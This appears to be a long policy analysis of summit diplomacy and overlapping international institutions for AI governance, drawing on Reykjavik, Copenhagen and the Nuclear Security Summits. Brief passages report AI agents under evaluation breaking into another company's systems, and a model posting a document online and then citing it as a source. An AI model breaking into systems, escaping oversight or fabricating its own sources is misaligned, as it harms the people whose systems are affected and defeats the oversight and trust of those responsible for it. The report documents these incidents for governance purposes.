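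On the first evening the leaders handed the details to their experts. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, led a group on arms control that worked until after six in the morning. The group stalled over whether each side should cut its own forces by half, which would have preserved Soviet advantages in some categories. Both men broke off during the night to consult their superiors, and Akhromeyev came back ready to accept equal ceilings. By morning they had agreed to limit each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, with a rule for counting the weapons on a bomber. A second group worked on human rights and regional conflicts.

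The next day, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to keep no more than 100 warheads each elsewhere. In an unscheduled afternoon session, they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks then collapsed because Gorbachev would not agree to the cuts unless Reagan confined testing of his missile defence programme to the laboratory, which Reagan thought would kill the programme. They left without a joint text or a date for their next meeting.

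Most newspapers reported a failure. But in February 1987 Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the rest of his package, and that July he accepted a worldwide ban on them. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and under it their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. The July 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons included the ceilings of 6,000 and 1,600 from the overnight session.

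The 1986 Reykjavik summit is good evidence that leaders can make progress without promising a result. Neither Reagan nor Gorbachev had told his public to expect a treaty, so both could leave without accepting terms they disliked. If Reagan had promised an agreement, he would have had a stronger reason to accept Gorbachev's demand that testing of space-based missile defenses be confined to the laboratory, or to sign something vague about future talks. Each side also learned how far the other would go, which a bland communiqué would not have recorded.

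Reykjavik is weak evidence for the value of unprepared conversation between leaders. American and Soviet negotiators had discussed intermediate-range missiles on and off since 1981, when Reagan proposed abolishing the whole category. Experts from both countries had also met in Moscow and Washington in the weeks before the summit. The leaders could resolve so much in two days because they already knew the options and specialists turned their general agreement into numbers. As at Rambouillet, officials did much of the lasting work.

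The loose agenda also had a drawback. Reagan had discussed eliminating ballistic missiles without consulting the European allies whose defence depended on them, and Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David in November to seek reassurance. If an agenda had been circulated in advance, she could have objected earlier, but her objections might have prevented the discussion.

People cite Reykjavik partly because a treaty followed. Other meetings that broke down had no such result. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Paris in May 1960, soon after Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Nikita Khrushchev demanded an apology, and the summit collapsed almost immediately, ending hopes for an early ban on nuclear tests.

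### Copenhagen, 2009

Many people expected the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 to produce a treaty. Two years earlier, in Bali, governments had set it as the deadline for an agreement on cutting emissions after 2012, and the United Nations ran a campaign called "Seal the Deal". But by the summer of 2009 the negotiating text was about 200 pages long, with disputed wording throughout.

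The deadline had the effect that supporters of public deadlines predict. In the weeks before the conference, China announced that by 2020 it would cut its carbon emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent from the 2005 level, and India announced a cut of 20 to 25 per cent in its emissions intensity. The United States offered to reduce its total emissions by about 17 per cent over the same period, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Korea also announced targets. Several of these governments had never before made a numerical offer internationally.

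By mid-November, the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, was proposing a political agreement first and a treaty later. On the second day of the conference, The Guardian published a leaked Danish draft that a small group of governments had seen. Many developing countries concluded that the host was preparing a deal without them.

More than 100 heads of state and government arrived for the final days and found no text ready to sign. On the last night, 18 December, Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main terms of the Copenhagen Accord, a short political agreement. A wider group of about 25 countries had worked on earlier drafts. In the Accord, governments recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C. They invited each country to submit its own target or planned actions by the end of January 2010. Rich countries promised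 close to $30 billion over three years to help poorer ones, and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. The leaders dropped a global target for 2050 and a deadline for turning the Accord into a treaty.

Obama announced the deal and flew home before the full conference had considered it. Delegates from countries including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu objected to the content or to the way a few leaders had negotiated it. The conference worked by consensus, so these objections prevented it from adopting the Accord. The following morning, the conference only "took note" of the document.

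Campaigners called the result a disaster, and European leaders who had wanted a treaty were openly disappointed. A year later in Cancún, the same conference formally adopted the temperature goal, the national pledges and the finance target, over Bolivia's objection. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments continued to let each country set its own target, and they extended the $100 billion goal to 2025. The OECD calculated that rich countries first reached that sum in 2022, two years late.

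Copenhagen therefore supports both sides. The promise of a result led governments to announce national targets and leaders to attend. It also made a partial agreement look like a collapse and left leaders one night to produce something they could announce. The trouble also had other causes. Any such text needed the consent of more than 190 governments, and the Senate had not passed a climate law to back Obama's offer. With a more modest aim, the leaders might have adopted much the same Accord without the recriminations, but some of the targets might never have appeared.

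### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

The AI summits have had no equivalent of the Bali deadline, and each host has started largely afresh. A month before the Paris summit of 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues noted in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that each summit had mostly followed its host's national priorities. India, the next host after Paris, also chose its own theme.

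| Summit | Official title | What the host emphasised | What received less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Severe risks from frontier models | Existing harms such as discrimination |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Little that Bletchley had covered, though leaders wrote less about severe risks |
| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and governance | Shared thresholds for severe risks |
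| New Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Development and access to AI | Joint government action on severe risks |

Even the narrow agenda of the first summit, at Bletchley, displaced other concerns. Before the summit, Chatham House reported that some sceptics thought warnings about extreme risks diverted attention from jobs and discrimination. Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI's short-term risks in London the week of the summit. According to Gulf Times, some attendees saw the speech as upstaging Sunak.

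France changed the summit's title and widened its subject. Velasco and colleagues saw advantages in this because more countries would have a reason to attend (the French government expected more than 90), but they worried that a broad agenda would draw the summits into other disputes, such as how to regulate social media. The summit's statement left out the shared risk thresholds planned in Seoul. The French government had not promised to finish that work, so it faced no obvious consequences for leaving them out.

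The agenda moved further in New Delhi. The summit's slogan was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", as Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told him that no credible Western summit would have chosen it, and she liked that it made happiness and welfare respectable subjects. The companies' voluntary commitments covered data on how people use AI and better performance in under-represented languages, with no explicit mention of the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on risk. Yet Sam Altman told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

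The Indian agenda had gaps even when judged by its own priorities. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo she was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, power infrastructure and the effect on artists. Job losses were a domestic concern too, because India has a very large technology workforce.

The hosts are only partly to blame for this. According to Brookings, the consultations before the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A host who wants dozens of governments to attend therefore has good reason to talk about access and skills. The UN organisers kept safety on the agenda by giving each subject its own session, though some participants in a Brookings discussion afterwards found the dialogue abstract.

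The G7 leaders at Evian made a similar choice in June 2026. Ministers had updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process in May, but the leaders did not mention the process in any of their texts. They adopted nine declarations, including one on the safety of children online. Evidently, a subject was more likely to reach the leaders if a declaration on it had been promised than if officials were already handling it.

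### Bletchley and New Delhi, before and after

The British government made modest promises for Bletchley, and Chatham House judged the plans by a similarly modest standard. It looked for momentum after the event, and thought it would be a good sign if another AI power, or a country with little AI capacity of its own, offered to host the next summit.

By that standard Bletchley succeeded within two days, because South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings. Gulf Times reported "landmark agreements" but said a global plan for overseeing AI was a long way off. The main governments still disagreed about regulation. Věra Jourová of the European Commission said she had come "to sell our AI Act", while China's vice minister for science and technology insisted that all countries had an equal right to develop AI. Sunak had not promised to settle these differences, so it would be unreasonable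 to call them a broken promise.

Low expectations are also easier to satisfy. A host who promises only a conversation can call almost any summit a success, but an agreement to meet again does not show that anyone has reduced a risk.

The Indian government set a public expectation for the New Delhi Declaration before releasing it. On 20 February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that at least 70 signatories were likely and called the summit "a grand success on many fronts", according to Perrigo. The declaration came out the next day with 88 signatories, so India did better than expected by that measure.

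A target for the number of signatories encourages a weak text, because the easiest way to attract signatories is to ask little of them. Perrigo described China as "all but absent" from the summit, yet China signed. The forecast cannot have weakened the wording, because officials had largely settled it by 10 February. But the forecast shows how a host can present a long list of signatories as the achievement while saying little about what they have agreed to do.

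Independent observers used other standards. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told Perrigo that full global consensus on governing AI was "a far cry from reality". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment went further and said he thought nothing forced governments into a global conversation, because companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. If he is right, a better agenda would not help unless those two countries wanted to use it.

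### A fixed agenda beside the host's own

To stop the subject of the summits from changing with each host, Velasco and colleagues proposed dividing each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI every year, meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones today. Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public interest, and the host would choose its subjects and invite many more countries to it. If leaders wanted to sign a political declaration, they would concentrate on Track 1.

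The memo suggests 15 countries and the European Union as possible members of Track 1, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Members would qualify through criteria such as AI capability, expertise or authority over leading developers. Those developers would also take part, perhaps as observers. A committee of members would keep a multi-year roadmap, and technical experts and ministers would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises.

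The memo compares four ways of setting an agenda:

| Who sets the agenda | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The host alone | Clear responsibility, and freedom to respond to new concerns | Subjects change each year and earlier work may lapse |
| Separate groups on different subjects | Specialised knowledge and more voices | The groups are hard to coordinate and may work in isolation |
| Three successive hosts together | Continuity over about 18 months | Large countries may dominate, and each host has less freedom |
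| An international committee | A long-term plan | Members may disagree, or one interest may gain too much influence |

The proposal combines the last two and leaves the host in charge of Track 2. Under this arrangement, the French government would have found it harder to drop the Seoul thresholds unnoticed, because a roadmap would have listed them as unfinished work. India would also have had a separate place for development.

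The memo lists several drawbacks. Countries outside Track 1 could see it as a small club deciding for everyone else. Separating advanced AI from other AI may be artificial, since fraud or a cyberattack can involve both. Hosts also put more political effort into a summit they can shape. Sunak and Macron put their own authority behind their meetings, and a leader might do less for an agenda that a committee had written.

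The memo understates some difficulties. A committee that included the United States and China would probably need the consent of both, so either could keep a subject off the fixed agenda. The proposal also gives hosts the final say over what their summit produces, so a determined host could still neglect Track 1. Although the memo recommends neutral venues, only Track 1 members could bid to host, and its suggested list omits Switzerland, the next host.

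The memo's contributors include summit specialists and Yoshua Bengio, but also two people from Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain a place in Track 1. According to the memo, not every author agrees with every recommendation. No host seems to have adopted the two-track plan since, perhaps because each host would have to give up some control for the benefit of later summits.

### The G20 in Florida

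The next test is the G20 leaders' meeting near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Donald Trump said long beforehand that the agenda would cover affordable energy, new technologies and removing burdensome regulations, according to TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit*. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a "concentrated group" after the G20 had grown into "basically the G100". At the start of November, the State Department described the themes more briefly as economic growth and security, according to Report.az's *Госдеп США назвал темы саммита лидеров G20 в Майами* (2026).

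The American government's main aim on AI is to stop other countries from creating new institutions to govern it. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that Washington would press other G20 members not to do so. A White House official announced this before a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, which Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

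The United States can easily achieve this aim, since it succeeds if the G20 does nothing. Stan points out that national regulators may treat agreed G20 language as a guide to what they can do, and that such language is harder to undo than a speech. A joint text rejecting new institutions would therefore be worse than no joint text for governments that want oversight.

The G20 leaders' meeting in Miami may well end without an agreed text. The G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta at the end of October and ended with a chair's statement by the United States alone, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. The newspaper's automated newsroom produced that article, so it deserves some caution. It quotes the meeting's host, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, as saying that a common line was very difficult to agree with participants in current wars around the table. The leaders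 could face the same problem.

### The British presidency and the Swiss summit

Britain takes over the G20 after Miami and has announced a far more ambitious aim. At the United Nations in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as reported in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he gave the result a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists the four "guardrails" he wants in it:

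- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants leaders to agree on this at the Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. Gill, the UN envoy, had told Goldberg that it would be in December. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards for discussion before Miami. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait a year to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

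ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups wrote principles that each country then applied. The comparison is encouraging about speed, since leaders met in Washington in November 2008 and agreed on a large package in London the following April. But by then the crisis had already damaged every major economy, and the American government wanted a joint response. Trump, by contrast, has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which also reports that the American testing centre receives about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

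Burnham has made failure more damaging by naming the compact a year in advance. The promise also affects domestic policy, because Britain intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although some members of parliament want stronger domestic oversight sooner. If the G20 talks stall, Britain could reach the end of 2027 without an international agreement or a dedicated AI law.

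However, his government also talks of a "coalition of the willing", so he could offer a stronger text to some G20 members if others refused it. That would make it easier to reject a weak compromise. According to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, the first task will be to win agreement on technical standards, there are disagreements inside the British government, and the timetable is tight.

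The Swiss AI summit in June 2027 falls between the UN's second dialogue on AI governance in May and the Manchester summit. The Swiss government has so far attracted much less attention than Burnham, and it could use this to treat its summit as preparation for Manchester and let testing experts narrow the technical differences, much as Nitze and Akhromeyev did. If it instead promised a grand declaration of its own, officials would have to negotiate two competing texts within six months.

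### How to tell which effect is stronger

Hosts are more likely to promise a result when they already expect one, so summits with ambitious aims might succeed more often even if announcing those aims had no effect. Counting successful summits will therefore not settle the dispute. Researchers would need to compare meetings on the same subject, with similar participants and similar chances of agreement, where one host promised a result and another did not. The Swiss and Manchester summits could come close to this if Switzerland avoids setting a target, though their guest lists will differ.

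Because Burnham has published his aims for the Manchester Compact so early, researchers can also do a simpler check by tracing the guardrail on independent experts from the British institute's draft standards to the final text. If negotiators add "where appropriate" in the last weeks and Burnham still announces a triumph, the critics will have a good example of a host settling for less. If governments announce new testing rules or budgets shortly before the summit, as China and India announced emissions targets before Copenhagen, the deadline will be partly responsible.

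Officials' own papers would be even better evidence, since they might show that a host accepted weaker wording for fear of ending the summit without a text. The American and Soviet records of Reykjavik are now public, and historians can follow the negotiations there almost line by line. The British government normally releases its files after 20 years, so those on Bletchley should start to appear in the early 2040s.

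## Working groups and overlapping institutions

A host who cannot get agreement on a stronger text can often get it on a new working group. Governments that disagree about testing rules may still appoint experts to study them, which gives every leader something to announce. Leaders, ministers and UN officials have launched at least half a dozen bodies and platforms on AI since 2023. Some diplomats and researchers think these add capacity the world lacks, while others think the newest ones repeat the work of older ones.

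### Why summits create new bodies

A new body is a convenient summit result because leaders can announce its name, its members and the date of its first meeting. It costs them very little at first because officials from existing ministries can attend the early meetings. Permanent staff have to be paid for later, often after the government has changed.

Setting up a working group lets leaders put off a dispute. Suppose half the governments at a summit want to require developers to report serious incidents and the other half oppose this. If they ask a working group to "consider options", neither side has lost, and the argument continues in a meeting that few journalists will cover.

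Delay can be productive if the working group has a definite job. In July 1989 the G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force to propose ways to stop criminals from laundering drug money through banks. It published 40 recommendations nine months later, and many governments have since written them into law. Ministers renewed the task force for fixed periods until 2019, when they made it permanent.

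Canada and France developed the idea for the Global Partnership on AI in 2018, around Canada's G7 presidency. The United States held back at first, partly because it thought the partnership would duplicate the OECD's work, but joined at the launch in 2020. The OECD hosted the secretariat from the start, and in July 2024 the members merged the partnership into the OECD's AI programme.

Most international organisations survive even when they achieve little. Gray's (2018) study of international economic organisations, *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classed about 38 per cent as "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. Only about a tenth had died. Later governments will therefore probably have to pay for a new AI body, or send people to its meetings, long after a leader announces it.

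### Which bodies do what

The table lists the main international bodies and proposals by function.

| Body or proposal | Main function | Members | Who runs it | One product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Testing methods | Nine countries and the EU | Britain coordinates | Guidance for outside evaluators, 2026 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Company reports on risk management, including incidents | G7, with 66 countries and regions in a Friends Group | OECD handles the reports | 25 reports in the first round |
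| International AI Safety Report | Scientific assessment | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 governments and organisations | British secretariat | Second full edition, 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | Scientific assessment | 40 experts | UN digital technology office | Brief on loss of control, 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion among governments | Open to all 193 UN members | Two national co-chairs | Geneva meeting, 2026 |
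| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation and capacity-building | 29 founding countries | Headquarters in Shanghai | Founding agreement, 2026 |
| New Delhi platforms | Shared tools and examples | Any country that wishes to join | Voluntary participants | Trusted AI Commons |
| Guterres's risk management framework | Nearly all of these | None yet | Nobody yet | A call for talks, 2026 |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024, where leaders said they intended to cooperate on safety science. Its members first met in San Francisco that November. According to the network's *Mission Statement*, they wanted to align their research, testing and guidance. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

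In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement mentioned no budget or staff for the network itself. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out that the new name omits "safety". The US government has also renamed its member institute twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The new names may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

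The institutes ran three joint testing exercises in the first year. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model to learn how small differences in method change a score. A larger group then tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The third exercise, in 2025, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

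Since then the members have concentrated on writing down what they learned. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that they completed their first guidance document in July 2026. The document covers how to choose a benchmark, how to make two evaluators' results comparable, and how to find out the most a model can do, since a cursory test may miss a dangerous ability. This work is useful, and no single institute could do it alone. But each institute still negotiates its own access to unreleased models, and the network gives Kenya no right to see what the British institute sees.

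G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and that October issued a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions. In March 2024, ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire before the OECD opened it to everyone in February 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the American advocacy group CAIDP.

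The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called this a modest result for a project backed by the main G7 economies. In May 2026 the OECD released a simpler version of the framework, which more than 50 organisations promised to use. OECD (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI among them, along with the Paris transport operator RATP, the online retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Reports from organisations like the last three may help their customers but will reveal little about the dangers of frontier models.

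Yoshua Bengio now has a leading role in both scientific assessments, because he co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, as EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reported. The members write annual reports on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, and UN officials cannot change their findings. They finished the first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

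Bengio's other team had narrowed its report to frontier risks, partly to leave the rest to the UN panel. The two bodies' work soon overlapped, however, when the panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that three conditions had coincided: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it. The UN released the brief as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. A yearly report could not have reached them so quickly, so the overlap was probably justified in this case.

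More institutions work on capacity-building than on any other function. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). The other founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists broad stated aims, including cooperation, governance and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but gives no budget or staff numbers. On 17 July, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars (InfoCom, *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI*, 2026), though the offer came from China and not from WAICO.

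António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN supports its own network for the same purpose, with 27 centres in five regions, the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026) reported. In the month of the WAICO signing, the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission to widen access, build trust and narrow digital divides. The commission's 40-odd members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society or universities, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026).

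At Bridgetown, Guterres proposed a framework that would overlap with almost every function in the table. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* lists what he wanted: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not do this alone. He did not specify which of these tasks the UN would take over and which it would leave to the institutes or the OECD.

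### Who would receive an incident report

Incident reporting is the clearest example of a task that governments have repeatedly endorsed without arranging for anyone to do it. Since 2023, officials have called for or praised it in at least six international texts and proposals. Some national and regional laws require it, and OpenAI has its own scheme.

| Source | What it covers | Who receives the report | Deadline |
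|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code and OECD questionnaire | How a company handles incidents in general | OECD, which publishes the answers | Yearly update invited |
| Norwegian and Finnish call | Sharing reports of serious incidents | Not named | None |
| US and Chinese readouts, September 2026 | A channel for major incidents | The other government | None published |
| Paris 2026 declaration | Value of sharing timely information | Not named | None |
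| Guterres at Bridgetown | Sharing lessons from serious incidents | Not named | None |
| Burnham's planned Manchester Compact | Quick reports by developers | Not settled | Not settled |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
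| OpenAI's own scheme | Unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and similar cases | The public | Set by the company |

Suppose an agent built on a released model disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies. If the hospital is in Europe, the developer would have to report to the EU within days. It might also have to report to California, whose law has its own definitions and form. If officials opened the American-Chinese channel, the US government might tell the Chinese government. The hospital would have its own duties under cybersecurity and medical rules. The developer would describe its procedures in its next answer to the OECD but would not have to mention the death.

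The Hugging Face break-in, which caused no reported injury, would fit these rules much less well. California's law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but lawyers could dispute whether it applies here. The European code counts a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident, but the related duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI was still evaluating these agents. A developer could reasonably conclude that it had to report such a case to several authorities, to one or to none.

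Developers most need to hear about each other's near misses, because near misses reveal a weakness before anyone dies. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not punish them, instead of to the regulator that licenses them. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, named aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields that had learned from incident reporting.

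OpenAI has begun to fill this gap for its own models. In September 2026 it published six undisclosed cases of misbehavior and promised to disclose others even if they had harmed nobody, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026). In one, a model put a document on the internet and then cited it as a source. Such reports are valuable, but OpenAI decides which cases qualify, and its competitors have no duty to do the same.

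The OECD published a common form for reporting AI incidents in February 2025, with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so governments do not need to design one from scratch. They still need to agree that developers should use it, name an office to receive the reports, and decide who else may read them, none of which another general endorsement of incident reporting would do.

### What overlap costs

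Each new body draws on the same small pool of government specialists, only a few hundred people, who can test a frontier model or judge someone else's test. Many of them also write guidance, review international reports and brief ministers before summits. Explaining the network's work to a new commission leaves them less time for testing.

Overlap between these institutions is hardest on small states. According to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, the UN panel found that most countries lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or participate meaningfully in governing them. In 2027, small states' officials can attend the UN's dialogue in New York, the Swiss summit and WAICO's meetings in Shanghai, while the G20 negotiates principles that may affect countries outside it. A ministry with two AI specialists has to skip some of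 these meetings or send a diplomat who cannot answer technical questions.

Drezner (2009) argued in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* that a growing number of overlapping institutions tends to favour powerful states. These states can afford the lawyers and experts needed to follow every forum, and they can move a subject to whichever forum suits them. Weaker states gain more from a single set of clear rules, because a powerful state cannot easily pretend that another rule applies.

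Governments can already choose the AI forum that suits them. A government that wants to look active without changing anything can join one of the voluntary New Delhi platforms. One that dislikes outside evaluation can praise capacity-building at the UN. Few delegates will object, because governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva dialogue.

The UN panel's first report also suggests that the number of frameworks is a poor measure of progress. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reported that more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist, but that people rarely test whether they work. The panel described the institutions that could provide independent assessments as still "embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, and did not conclude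 that the world has too many institutions. Governments' efforts therefore overlap far more in their principles than in their laboratories.

### What overlap insures against

*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) is the best-known defence of overlapping institutions. It uses "regime complex" to mean a loose set of institutions that deal with parts of the same problem, with no single body in charge. In climate policy these included the UN convention, the Montreal Protocol, development banks and agreements among small groups of countries. Keohane and Victor thought the arrangement arose because governments had different interests and faced great uncertainty, and that a single comprehensive treaty was unlikely to replace it.

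Keohane and Victor saw two main advantages in a set of overlapping institutions. Governments can adopt different rules for different parts of a problem, and they can change one part without reopening the rest. Keohane and Victor also warned that a badly designed set could produce confusion and a race towards weaker rules. They proposed judging such arrangements by standards such as whether the parts fit together and whether members answer for what they do.

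The American record in AI partly supports this defence. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025 and withdrew its backing from Bengio's report a year later, but it remained in the network of institutes. China does not belong to that network, but it has an adviser on Bengio's panel and takes part at the UN. If one organisation had handled all this work, either government could have withdrawn from all of it by leaving that organisation.

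A simple calculation shows how much insurance extra forums provide. If each forum has a chance q of being blocked, and the obstacles are unrelated, the chance that at least one of k forums stays open is

p = 1 − q^k

With q at 70 per cent, a single forum has a 30 per cent chance of staying open, while the chance that at least one of three stays open is 66 per cent. This assumes that the obstacles are unrelated. If the same government would block the same rule everywhere, three forums are no better than one. The United States objects to global governance and would probably oppose a strong rule on testing in the G20, the UN and any new body that needed its consent. Overlap protects technical work from a dispute in one forum much better than it protects a contested rule.

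Forums can also be very hard to replace. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible" and that governments could never build the organisation again today, Stokel-Walker reported. Guterres pointed out that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, so for them the dialogue did not duplicate anything.

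The value of overlap also depends on the task. When two institutes test the same model separately, a disagreement between their results can expose an error, so some duplication is worthwhile. Comparing two scientific reports can expose errors in the same way. Incident reports are different because a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and each extra recipient makes it easier to assume that someone else has been told.

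### The Nuclear Security Summits

Leaders have run a series of summits on a dangerous technology once before, and then deliberately ended it. In April 2009 President Barack Obama announced an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, so that terrorists could not steal enough to build a bomb. He then invited other leaders to four summits, in Washington (2010), Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington again (2016).

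The first Nuclear Security Summit brought together 47 countries and three international organisations. The leaders issued a short communiqué and a longer work plan, which listed practical steps such as ratifying treaties, training guards and converting research reactors to fuel that can't be used in a bomb. Both documents were voluntary. The communiqué had to suit countries with very different nuclear programmes, and it repeated that each state was responsible for its own nuclear security.

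Individual countries made the more productive commitments. American officials encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a pledge their country could carry out alone. About 30 governments made more than 50 pledges in 2010. Ukraine, for example, promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, the kind suitable for weapons, by the next summit. The last shipment left in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, judged that governments had kept about 80 per cent of the 2010 pledges by the Seoul summit.

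From 2012, groups of countries also offered joint pledges, which officials called "gift baskets". In The Hague, 35 countries promised to build International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommendations into their national rules and to accept regular outside reviews. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join. The sponsors then had the IAEA circulate the text so that any state could join later. China and India did so around the time of the 2016 summit.

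Outsiders could measure some of the results. The White House reported in 2016 that countries had removed or disposed of more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that scores nuclear security, the number of countries holding at least a kilogram of these materials fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016.

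The removals came to about 0.2 per cent of the world's nearly 1,900 tonnes of weapons-usable material. Most of the rest belonged to military programmes, which the summits hardly addressed. The removed material mattered more than its weight suggests, because much of it had been kept at poorly guarded civilian sites. The United States was already paying for removals before the summits began, and some would have happened anyway. The summits' clearest effect was on timing, since governments hurried to finish removals before their leaders met.

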